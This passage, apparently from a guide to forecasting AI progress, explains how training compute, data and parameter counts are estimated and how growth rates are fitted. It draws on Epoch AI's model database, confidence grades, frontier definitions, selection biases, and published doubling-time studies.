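OpenAI supplied only the number of chip-days, so Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the number format. The utilisation rates it quotes elsewhere range from 10%, for a team that makes little effort to optimise, to a reported 62%, for a large Google system. A guess of 30% could therefore be off by a factor of two or three. The number format matters because chips run faster when they store numbers less precisely, so their data sheets list several peak speeds. For MedBERT, a small medical model trained on a single V100, Epoch AI puts the uncertainty from the unreported format at a factor of four.

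Chip-time can also include work that 6 × N × D leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them in the backward pass. Epoch AI's database has one utilisation field that excludes this repeated work and another for the chip's measured throughput, and mixing them up would bias the estimate. Sudden jumps in loss during DeepSeek-V4's training also forced DeepSeek-AI to resume from an earlier state. The discarded steps used chip-time but don't appear in the token count.

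The two methods still agree quite well when both can be used. The figures for Llama 2 come from Epoch AI and the others from OpenAI.

| Model | Counting operations | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
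| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |

The two methods differ here by at most a factor of 1.5, and by at most 1.7 in Epoch AI's own comparison of several models. But models that allow both calculations are well documented, so errors are probably larger where only the hardware method is possible. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

### Estimating from benchmark scores

For some closed models, outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware, and Epoch AI may then estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute a typical model would need to match the closed model's scores. Combining several benchmarks makes the estimate more stable, and leaving out some of the scores shows how much it depends on any one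 benchmark. Epoch AI also factors in what it knows about the developer's chips.

More compute, better data and better training methods all raise a model's score, so this method can't separate their effects. To limit the problem when estimating compute for leading 2024 models, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more so. The method would still overestimate the compute of a closed model more efficient than those.

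The estimates also become very sensitive near the top of a benchmark, where the curve flattens. On a curve where ten times the compute lifts a score from 50% to 88%, going from 50% to 52% implies about 10% more compute, while going from 97% to 99% implies 3.6 times the compute. A few errors in the benchmark's answer key could produce that two-point difference.

These estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute affects benchmark scores, because the calculation places each closed model on or near the fitted curve. Plotting the scores against the estimates would recover that curve and make compute look like a better predictor than it is. Epoch AI recommends removing such entries, and its database has a field for the estimation method that users can filter by.

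### Splitting compute growth into parameters and data

Because C is a product, its growth is the growth in parameters times the growth in tokens seen, and the OOMs add up. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024:

parameters: 405 ÷ 175 = 2.31-fold, or 0.36 OOMs

tokens seen: 16 ÷ 0.3 = 53.3-fold, or 1.73 OOMs

compute: 2.31 × 53.3 = 123-fold, or 2.09 OOMs

Measured in orders of magnitude, data accounts for 83% of the growth in compute. Over these 4.15 years, compute grew 3.2× a year, tokens 2.6× and parameters only 1.2×. Keeping to the Chinchilla ratio would have split the growth evenly between tokens and parameters, but GPT-3 started with far too little data for its size. The growth in parameters came from both depth and width. Depth rose 1.3-fold, from 96 to 126 blocks, which accounts for about 6% of the growth in compute on the same scale.

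Training compute grew 31-fold from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The increase came entirely from more data, since the number of tokens rose 110-fold while the parameters used per token fell to 28% of GPT-3's.

Epoch AI's trend figures suggest a similar split. If compute grows 5× a year and language datasets grow 3.7×, parameters should grow about 1.35× a year (5 ÷ 3.7), and data again accounts for 81% of the total. The two trends cover different models and periods, so the match with the Llama example may be partly coincidence.

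Such a split requires the number of tokens processed in training, not the dataset size. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, parameters rose 117-fold and the dataset size in Epoch AI's list rose 34-fold. Multiplying the two gives a nearly 4,000-fold rise in compute, but the list shows a rise of only about 160-fold. Judging by the list's compute figure for GPT-2, OpenAI trained that model for roughly 20 passes over its small dataset.

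## Choosing and checking a trend dataset

A forecaster can estimate one model's compute with a few lines of arithmetic, but a trend requires data on many models, so forecasters usually start from a database. Epoch AI has the largest public one, which it started for a 2022 study of compute trends. In November 2026 it held 3,731 models, the earliest from 1950. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) provides it as a free spreadsheet file, updated daily.

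### How models get in

A model qualifies for the database if it learns from data, has been trained, and is reliably documented. Most entries meet only these minimum requirements. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model also counts as notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, has over 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, cost a lot to train, or mattered historically. Staff can add others at their discretion.

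The dataset includes an early learning machine called the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, even though it has no paper of its own. It excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of machine because nobody trained a model for it. *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a study of how small game-playing models improve with compute, is not notable because it had few citations, used little compute and set no record.

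| Subset | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Documented, learned and trained | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Possibly over 10²³ FLOP | At least about a third of GPT-3's compute, known or suspected | 521 |
| Frontier | Among the largest by compute at release | 138 |

### What the database records

Many cells are empty. Epoch AI publishes the coverage of each field, and the ones that matter most for trends vary widely.

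| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence grade | 3,535 | 95% |
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Notes on evidence and reasoning | 1,690 | 45% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Passes over the data | 809 | 22% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |

A cost trend can therefore use at most 225 models, however many rows the file has. Nearly every model has a publication date, but some dates are approximate. If Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters July 1. This hardly affects a ten-year trend, but it can change which of two models from the same year appears to have come first.

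Some rows also share a training run, because the compute figure for a fine-tuned model can include the training of its base model. Treating the two rows as separate runs would count one large run twice in a trend. The base-model field, which is filled in for 709 entries, makes these pairs easy to find.

Copies of the database need checking too. DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, a third-party copy, describes a database of over 2,800 models but lists its main file as having about 21,000 entries. The larger figure is probably a count of lines of text, because abstracts and notes contain line breaks and one model can take up several lines. The dataset-size column also has a different name in this copy than in a file another user downloaded in May 2026, so a script written for one file can fail on the other.

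### Building a depth series by hand

None of the documented fields gives the number of layers, and neither does any column in DataHub's lists for all models, notable models and large-scale models. Anyone who wants a depth series has to collect it from papers, released model files or code.

Finding the depth of a language model with downloadable weights is quick. The release normally includes a configuration file that gives the number of blocks, often as "num_hidden_layers". Technical reports also give the number. OpenAI lists 36 blocks for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 24 for gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI's accessibility field, which covers 77% of models, shows which entries have downloadable weights.

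The open-source library timm contains code for hundreds of image models. Its 152-layer ResNet has four stages of 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks, for the same total of 50 as the published design. A script that counts every convolutional and fully connected layer gets 156, because four of the shortcuts have a small convolution of their own to match the dimensions of the arrays being added. Counting the batch normalisation steps, which also have learned weights, would add another 155. To match the hand counts, the script has to count only the convolutional and fully connected layers on the longest main path.

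A time series of model depth needs a column for the unit (layers or blocks) and one for the source of each count. It will lack the leading closed models, no matter how much work goes into compiling it.

### Other datasets, and how independent they are

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts Epoch AI's figures for parameters, compute and data. Its most useful addition is a split between compute that developers reported and compute that Epoch AI estimated. A model's compute counts as reported if developer reporting is at least one of the methods behind the figure. The charts are labeled as last updated on March 12, 2025, but Our World in Data retrieved the data in November 2026, so the retrieval date is the one to record.

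*Research and Development* (2026), part of the yearly AI Index report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers notable models. Epoch AI is the report's data partner for these models, according to Business Data Solutions' wiki page *AI Index*. If the AI Index, Our World in Data and Epoch AI all show the same trend, that counts as only one piece of evidence.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* covers about 15 landmark models, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. It gives compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Neil Thompson and colleagues, draws on more than a thousand papers to compare computation with benchmark error on tasks such as image classification and translation. Its data are better suited to studying how much compute an improvement required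 than to tracking the largest training runs.

Papers with Code was a website of benchmark leaderboards with links to papers and software. Some leaderboards listed parameter counts, but the site's data on compute was always limited. Meta, its owner, closed it in July 2025, so surviving copies contain no later data.

| Dataset | Main contents | Period | Relation to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | Parameters, compute, data | 1950s to 2026 | Republishes its data |
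| Stanford HAI, AI Index | Counts and trends of notable models | New edition each year | Uses its list of notable models |
| OpenAI, *AI and Compute* | Training compute | 2012 to 2017 | Separate estimates |
| Thompson and colleagues | Benchmark error and compute | To about 2020 | Separate collection |
| Papers with Code | Benchmark scores and code | To July 2025 | Helped it find models |

Even the separate datasets overlap with Epoch AI's. In *Acknowledgements*, Owen and Rahman name Papers with Code as one of Epoch AI's sources of models and thank the *AI and Compute* researchers. All the datasets also draw on the same published papers, so an error in one paper can appear in every dataset.

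Datasets can disagree about the same model. OpenAI's two estimates for the Seq2Seq translation model are both close to 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but Epoch AI lists 5.6 × 10¹⁹ for Seq2Seq LSTM, about seven times as much. OpenAI and Epoch AI may have counted different things, such as one network or a whole ensemble. A user who needs that data point should find out what each counted before choosing a figure.

### What the confidence grades mean

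Epoch AI grades each entry Confident, Likely or Speculative. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each grade has stood for a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The last column below converts the errors into years of growth, assuming compute grows 5× a year.

| Grade | Error either way | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Years of growth |
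|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Likely | 10× | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 1.4 |
| Speculative | 31× | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 |

Epoch AI grades a compute estimate Confident when the developer has reported its chips and training time, and Likely when the evidence is a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast. Speculative estimates rest on weaker evidence, such as the compute of models with similar abilities. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4, which has a listed compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Speculative interval around that figure runs from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or from about 2 to about 2,000 times GPT-3's compute.

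The grade is easy to misread because it covers compute, parameters and dataset size together. It describes the least certain of the values entered, which is usually compute, so a row graded Speculative can contain a parameter count that the developer published. At least 2,106 graded rows have no compute figure, and a Confident grade on one of these is no use for forecasting compute.

Large errors matter less in a trend if they are independent. Take the average, on a logarithmic scale, of 25 Speculative estimates. Its error shrinks by the square root of 25:

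31^(1/√25) = 31^(1/5) ≈ 2

So the average is accurate to within about a factor of two. But if all 25 estimates rest on the same wrong assumption about chip utilisation, averaging them won't reduce the error it causes. A constant error would shift the level but not the growth rate. An error that grew over time, for instance because developers had become more secretive, would distort the growth rate too.

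### Which models count as frontier

Epoch AI's description of the fields defines a frontier model as one in the top five by training compute at release, but its overview and list of common questions use the top ten. The citation threshold is also inconsistent, at 5,000 in the inclusion rules and 1,000 in the common questions.

Meta's OPT-175B, from May 2022, shows how much the frontier rule matters. Epoch AI lists its compute as 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Five earlier language models on the list used more (PaLM, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Megatron-Turing, Gopher and Chinchilla). OPT-175B was sixth at best, so a top-five rule excludes it and a top-ten rule probably includes it. Chinchilla, just ahead of it, is listed at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 1.35 times as much. Even estimates labeled "Confident" can be off by a factor of three, so their order is uncertain.

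A user can find out which rule the downloaded file follows by sorting the models by date and counting, for each flagged model, how many earlier models used more compute. If more than a few flagged models rank sixth to tenth, the file probably follows the looser rule. A few could have those ranks under the stricter rule because Epoch AI revised an estimate.

A forecaster can also define the frontier afresh. *Data Dictionary*, the documentation for one user's analysis of the database, states that "there is no neutral definition" and sets out three rules to compare with Epoch AI's flag:

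- the ten models with the most compute among releases of the preceding year
- each organisation's largest model in each calendar year
- every model with at least 10²³ FLOP

The fixed threshold is the least suitable for measuring growth. Only the largest models passed it in 2020, but many mid-sized ones did by 2025, so the compute of the typical model above it grows more slowly than that of the leading models. Ranking avoids this problem, but a model whose compute Epoch AI has overestimated is more likely to reach the top five. Frontier figures therefore tend to be somewhat too high, especially where many are rated Speculative.

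### Checking the gpt-oss-120b entry

Epoch AI lists 150 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, a figure that was probably back-calculated from compute. A quick test for such entries is to divide the listed compute by 6 × active parameters and compare the result with the listed token count.

| Model | Listed compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Tokens implied | Tokens listed | Tokens the developer published |
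|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 32 billion | 16 trillion | 16 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | 3.61 billion | 25 trillion | 23 trillion | "trillions" |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.13 billion | 159 trillion | 150 trillion | "trillions" |

All four rows match closely, so a match alone doesn't reveal a problem. For Qwen3 and Kimi K2, the developers published the token counts, and anyone can calculate the compute from them. For the gpt-oss models, the token counts were probably calculated from compute, which was itself calculated from chip-hours. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips for the larger model and a little over a tenth as many for the smaller. That would also explain the sixfold gap between their token counts, since the larger model has 8.9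 times the compute but only 1.4 times the active parameters.

If so, the figure of 150 trillion tokens depends heavily on the assumed number format. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, so 2.1 million hours at full speed would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to 32% of that, a normal utilisation. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at half the speed, and the same utilisation would give about 80 trillion tokens. The file's column of notes on dataset size is worth reading before including this entry in a data trend. Unless the notes cite a separate source for the token count, the entry only repeats information from the compute column.

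The documentation's own example row has a similar dependence. For Llama 2 70B, the listed compute of 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP is roughly the average of the estimates from counting operations and from chip time. The row's utilisation of 41.9% is that compute divided by the chips' peak output over the reported hours, so it can't be used to check the compute.

### Selection bias and late additions

The notability rules can themselves create growth in the data. A model qualifies on cost if training it cost more than $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the threshold rises with each new record, so the models that qualify this way become more expensive by definition.

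Few papers collect 5,000 citations in their first year, so a new model is more likely to qualify through its cost, its number of users or a benchmark record than through the citation rule. Older years contain more models that qualified through citations, and many of those were small. The typical notable model would therefore appear to grow over time even if every kind of developer kept its models the same size.

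DataHub's copy contains a possible example. According to a caption there, the median model's compute grew about 44-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute for frontier language models grew about 5× a year. Smaller developers may have caught up somewhat, but most of the jump more likely came from a change in which models made the list. Trends in the largest models are less affected by this bias because they don't depend on how many small models the list includes.

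Coverage also varies by period. In June 2026 the database had 2,337 language and vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 283 from 2010 to 2018. Adding a few models from the years just after AlexNet could noticeably change an average for those years.

Recent years are incomplete for a different reason. Epoch AI searches the web automatically every week and aims to add major models within two weeks, but lesser ones can take months. The notable list grew from 1,011 models in early May 2026 to 1,128 in November, and some of the additions may be older models. Stanford HAI's finding that 2025 produced fewer notable models than 2024 is provisional, because late additions and slowly accumulating citations will raise the 2025 count more than the 2024 count. Anyone publishing a trend should keep a dated copy of the file so that others can reproduce the result.

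Epoch AI reduces some of these biases by favouring the model with the most compute when a developer releases a family of models, so that one design doesn't dominate the statistics. An older guide from Epoch AI describes a column for excluding smaller siblings from analysis, spot checks, and a "Wrong" label for entries with known mistakes. Reviewers compare each new entry with similar models from the same year but don't repeat every calculation, so they catch errors of a factor of a thousand more reliably than errors of a factor of two.

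### Falling disclosure

A database can only be as complete as the information developers release, and the biggest developers release less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether each discloses the size of its training data and the compute used in its final training run. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and compute were among the topics that companies disclosed least about.

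Part of the fall occurred because the researchers rewrote many of the index's indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Scores also fell at companies they had rated before, by 14 points at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, though the new indicators affect those comparisons too. AI21 Labs provides clearer evidence of reduced disclosure, since it reported training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but disclosed no figure in 2025.

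Developers who release a model's weights don't always disclose how they trained it. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The last three supply many of the data points in recent language-model trends.

Stanford HAI finds that several of the most resource-intensive systems now lack published parameter counts and training durations, as well as dataset sizes. In its summary of the 2026 AI Index, United Nations University notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while independent estimates of compute kept rising. This plateau may be partly real, since most of the recent growth in compute came from data. But it would also appear if the developers of the largest models had stopped reporting, so a forecaster can't tell from published figures alone whether models have stopped growing.

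Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still lists some models whose compute is unknown but probably exceeds 10²³ FLOP, marking them as unconfirmed. In 2024, these included Claude 3 and Sora. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed releases from seven companies known to have enough chips, including Google, OpenAI and xAI. It then searched leaderboards for other models that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to exceed that level.

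The leaderboard search can find large models from little-known developers, but it also picks up efficient models that reached the same score with less compute, and it misses models that companies keep private. Unconfirmed models have no compute figure, so they only show that there is a gap in the trend. Estimates from benchmark scores fill part of that gap, but they have wide error bars. Fitting the trend twice, once with all the estimates and once with only developer-reported figures, would show how much the result depends on the estimates. The second fit has its own bias, though, because it leaves out most of the companies likely to have the largest models.

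## Fitting a growth rate

A forecaster can use a list of models and their dates to estimate how fast compute, data or parameters have grown. The estimate depends heavily on which models and years the forecaster includes. Published doubling times for training compute since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years.

### A straight line through the logarithms

If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and the models lie along a straight line:

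log₁₀(C) = a + b × t

Here t is the date in years, a sets the height of the line, and the slope b is the growth in OOMs per year. Real models scatter around the line, so forecasters usually fit it by least squares, which finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Without the logarithms, the largest model would be so far above the others that the fit would depend almost entirely on it.

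Six large language models from Epoch AI's list make a small example. Dates are in years since the start of 2019.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | t | log₁₀(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 0.12 | 21.28 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.40 | 23.49 |
| Megatron-Turing | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.78 | 23.93 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.26 | 24.40 |
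| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.20 | 25.32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.56 | 25.58 |

The average date is 2.89 and the average logarithm is 24.00. Writing Σ for a sum over the six models, the slope is:

b = Σ (t − 2.89) × (log₁₀(C) − 24.00) ÷ Σ (t − 2.89)² = 14.40 ÷ 18.89 = 0.76

That is 0.76 OOMs a year, or 5.8× a year. GPT-3 lies furthest from the line, with 4.2 times the fitted compute for its date, so it is the natural outlier to remove. Starting in 2020 instead of 2019 removes GPT-2. A later end date adds xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

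| Models in the fit | OOMs per year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.76 | 5.8× | 4.7 months |
| Without GPT-3 | 0.83 | 6.8× | 4.3 months |
| Without GPT-2 | 0.55 | 3.6× | 6.5 months |
| Without GPT-2, with Grok 4 | 0.62 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |

Moving the start by one year changes the fitted growth rate more than removing the outlier does. Models at either end of the window have the most leverage on the slope, while removing Megatron-Turing, which is near the middle, would have almost no effect. None of the four fits is a mistake, but after five years a projection at 5.8× per year would be about 11 times higher than one at 3.6×.

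### Resampling the models

Leaving out each of the six models in turn gives growth rates from 3.6× to 8.0× a year, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 5.8× alone. The standard way to get a range is the bootstrap, in which software draws six models at random from the six, allowing repeats, and refits the line. One draw might contain GPT-2 and GPT-4 twice each and leave out Megatron-Turing and Llama 3.1, which gives 8.9× a year. After a thousand draws, the software discards the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the slopes. The remaining slopes span a 90% interval.

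In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) also accounted for uncertainty in the compute estimates. In each of their 1,000 draws, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, because two ways of estimating the same model's compute often differ by about a factor of two.

The bootstrap measures only how much the slope depends on which models happened to be in the sample. To see the effect of a different start year or a different rule for which models count, the forecaster has to change that choice and fit the line again.

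### Published growth rates for compute

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of October 2017. The analysis now gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, though AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes 3.5 from the original post. If compute had doubled every 18 months, a popular version of Moore's law for chips, it would have grown only 12-fold. OpenAI chose about 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available for an estimate. The sample therefore consists of unusually large projects, and OpenAI aimed for each estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

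Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems and charted 121 of them, dating from 1952 to 2022. Their estimate of growth after 2010 was much lower than OpenAI's.

| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | about 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 notable systems | 1952 to 2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
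| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 ordinary-sized systems | 2010 to 2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 unusually large systems | late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | all notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | top ten at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | top five language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

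The larger sample does not explain the slower trend. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they had 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2). Extending the same fit to February 2022 lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. They also show that separating the largest models from the rest would be enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's estimate, even without the extra years.

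By contrast, the choice of start date for the deep-learning period barely changes the estimated doubling time, which is 5.6 months starting in 2010 and 5.7 months starting in 2012, the year of AlexNet. The doubling time before 2010 is less certain than it appears when quoted. The paper gives 20 months in its abstract, 21.3 in its results and 18 in its conclusion, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. In its addendum on older systems, OpenAI found a doubling time of about two years.

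Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, published in 2024, had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. It recommends summarizing recent growth as 4× to 5× a year. Epoch AI's dashboard currently gives 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. That figure is within the paper's range, so the two results don't show an acceleration. The dashboard follows the top five language models, while the paper's rate of 4.2× covers the top ten models of every kind and starts two years earlier.

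### The apparent stall after 2017

In early 2021, growth in training compute seemed to have nearly stopped. Lyzhov, in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), counted around ten doublings in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. Lyzhov estimated that returning to OpenAI's trend line would have required training a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

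Larger models began to appear within months. Megatron-Turing used 2.8 times GPT-3's compute in October 2021, PaLM used 8 times as much in April 2022, and GPT-4 used about 68 times as much in March 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, passed 100 times GPT-3's compute in December 2023, nearly three years later than the old trend implied. Lyzhov was right that compute had stopped doubling every 3.4 months, but readers who concluded that it had stopped growing were wrong.

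Even the stall may have depended on a single estimate, that of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. By Lyzhov's figures, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was two and a half years older. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to generate training data by playing games against itself, so the lower figure may leave those games out.

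With the lower figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, instead of every 3.3. That alone doesn't refute OpenAI's trend, because the doubling time from AlexNet to Google's translation system GNMT (September 2016, 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in the same list) is still 3.5 months. But the record then rises only to 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP by May 2018, set by an image network, and GPT-3 exceeds that 36-fold two years later. The period of little growth therefore moves to 2016–2018, and most of what Lyzhov saw as a slowdown becomes a period of rapid growth. A forecaster in 2021 would have drawn a different conclusion about the future depending on which figure they used for AlphaGo Zero.

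### One trend or several

Sevilla and colleagues explain the same years by dividing the models into two groups. In their account, large companies began a separate series of very expensive projects in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. These projects used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, while the compute used by ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months.

The split has some support, since ordinary models grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2016, which fits the idea that the large models had broken away from them. However, the researchers first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a rule that reproduced their choice. Under this rule, a model is large if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above the average for models of about the same date. Lowering the threshold to 0.54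 raised the number of large models from 20 to 32 but changed their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The exact threshold therefore matters little, but whether to separate the large models at all is debatable, and the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction.

Epoch AI dropped this rule in its 2024 study and defined frontier models as those in the top ten by compute at release. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, the old rule gives growth of 3.7× a year and the new one 5.3×. The choice of ten matters little, since every cutoff from five to twenty gives between 5.1× and 5.5×. In a separate analysis of what drives compute growth, Epoch AI found no significant difference between the top five, ten and fifteen, and little change when it started the fit in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

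The 2024 study also compared a straight line with one that bends. A bent line always fits at least as well, so the researchers used a score that penalises the extra parameters. For the top ten models, the bent line scored better in every bootstrap sample. The bend falls somewhere between late 2016 and mid-2019, after which growth was 4.2× a year. For notable models as a whole, the bent line scored better in only 42% of samples, so a single trend describes them about as well. One plausible explanation for the bend, which Epoch AI offers without confidence, is that early deep-learning experiments had used far less computing power than was available, and growth slowed once bigger runs required large dedicated clusters.

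The study excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its 4.2× estimate. Including them lowers the estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3× a year, because two high points near the start of a period flatten the fitted line.

These results also show that a bootstrap interval doesn't account for the choice of which period to fit. For the top ten models, the 90% interval is 4.9× to 5.7× over the whole period and 3.6× to 4.9× after the bend. Each interval looks precise, but they meet only at 4.9×, and the choice of period matters more than the width of either.

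Very few models are record-setters, meaning they used more compute than every earlier model, and one extreme model can keep later ones from setting records. Sevilla and colleagues found seven records from 2016 to 2022, with a doubling time of 8.5 months. When they excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the number of records rose to nine, because later models no longer had to beat those two, and the doubling time fell to 7.5 months. They advise against relying on fits to record-setters. A running top five or top ten stays close to the frontier but depends less on any one project.

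Including every model causes a different problem when forecasting the largest runs. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but compute for the top ten has grown about 5× a year since mid-2020. Language models started out using less compute than the largest game-playing and image systems and caught up around the time of GPT-3. Projecting 9.5× forward would extend the faster growth of that catch-up period, which has already ended.

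### Published growth rates for data

Estimates for training data differ even more. In fits from 2022, image datasets grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude (1.3×) a year and text datasets by 0.23 (1.7×) since 1990. Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow 3.7× a year, doubling every 6.4 months. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gives a doubling time of eight months, or 2.8× a year. That is probably an older figure from Epoch AI, which supplies the index's model data.

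The period covered explains much of the difference for text. The 2022 fit spans three decades and ends just before developers went from training on 0.3 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. Growth for images was slow partly because researchers habitually reused datasets. From 1998 to 2016, about a third of notable vision models trained on one of two standard collections, ImageNet or the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each reuse added another point at the same dataset size, which flattened the fitted line.

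The fitted growth rate also depends on which models are in the sample. Many language models of the 2010s in Epoch AI's list trained on small standard test collections, and one size, 930,000 words, appears repeatedly. As such models disappear from the list, the typical dataset grows much faster than the largest one. Among the largest datasets, Epoch AI lists 390 billion words for GNMT in 2016, slightly more than the 370 billion it lists for GPT-3 in 2020. The list mixes words and tokens, but that can't account for much of the spread in these rates.

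| From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, September 2016 | Qwen3, April 2025 | 1.7× |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Qwen3, April 2025 | 2.5× |
| Gopher, December 2021 | Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | 5.2× |

Each of these rates uses only two models, so they are cruder than a fitted line. Still, the 3.7× rate describes language models in general, so a forecaster estimating how much text the largest future runs will need should fit the largest datasets separately. The 5.2× rate comes from years when developers were making a one-time correction for their earlier neglect of data.

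### Parameters and the gap of 2020 to 2022

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) fitted trends to data on 238 models and found that parameter counts grew by 0.1 OOMs a year from 1952 to 2018, then by 0.9 OOMs a year until 2022. This break came about three years after the one they had seen in compute. They suggest that attention had shifted to language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

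The rate of 0.9 OOMs a year depends on treating all models after 2018 as one group. Between 2020 and 2022, many language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few were in between. Separate fits give 0.5 OOMs a year for the models below this gap and no trend for those above it. The apparent surge therefore came partly from a cluster of very large models, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020, whose sizes didn't keep growing.

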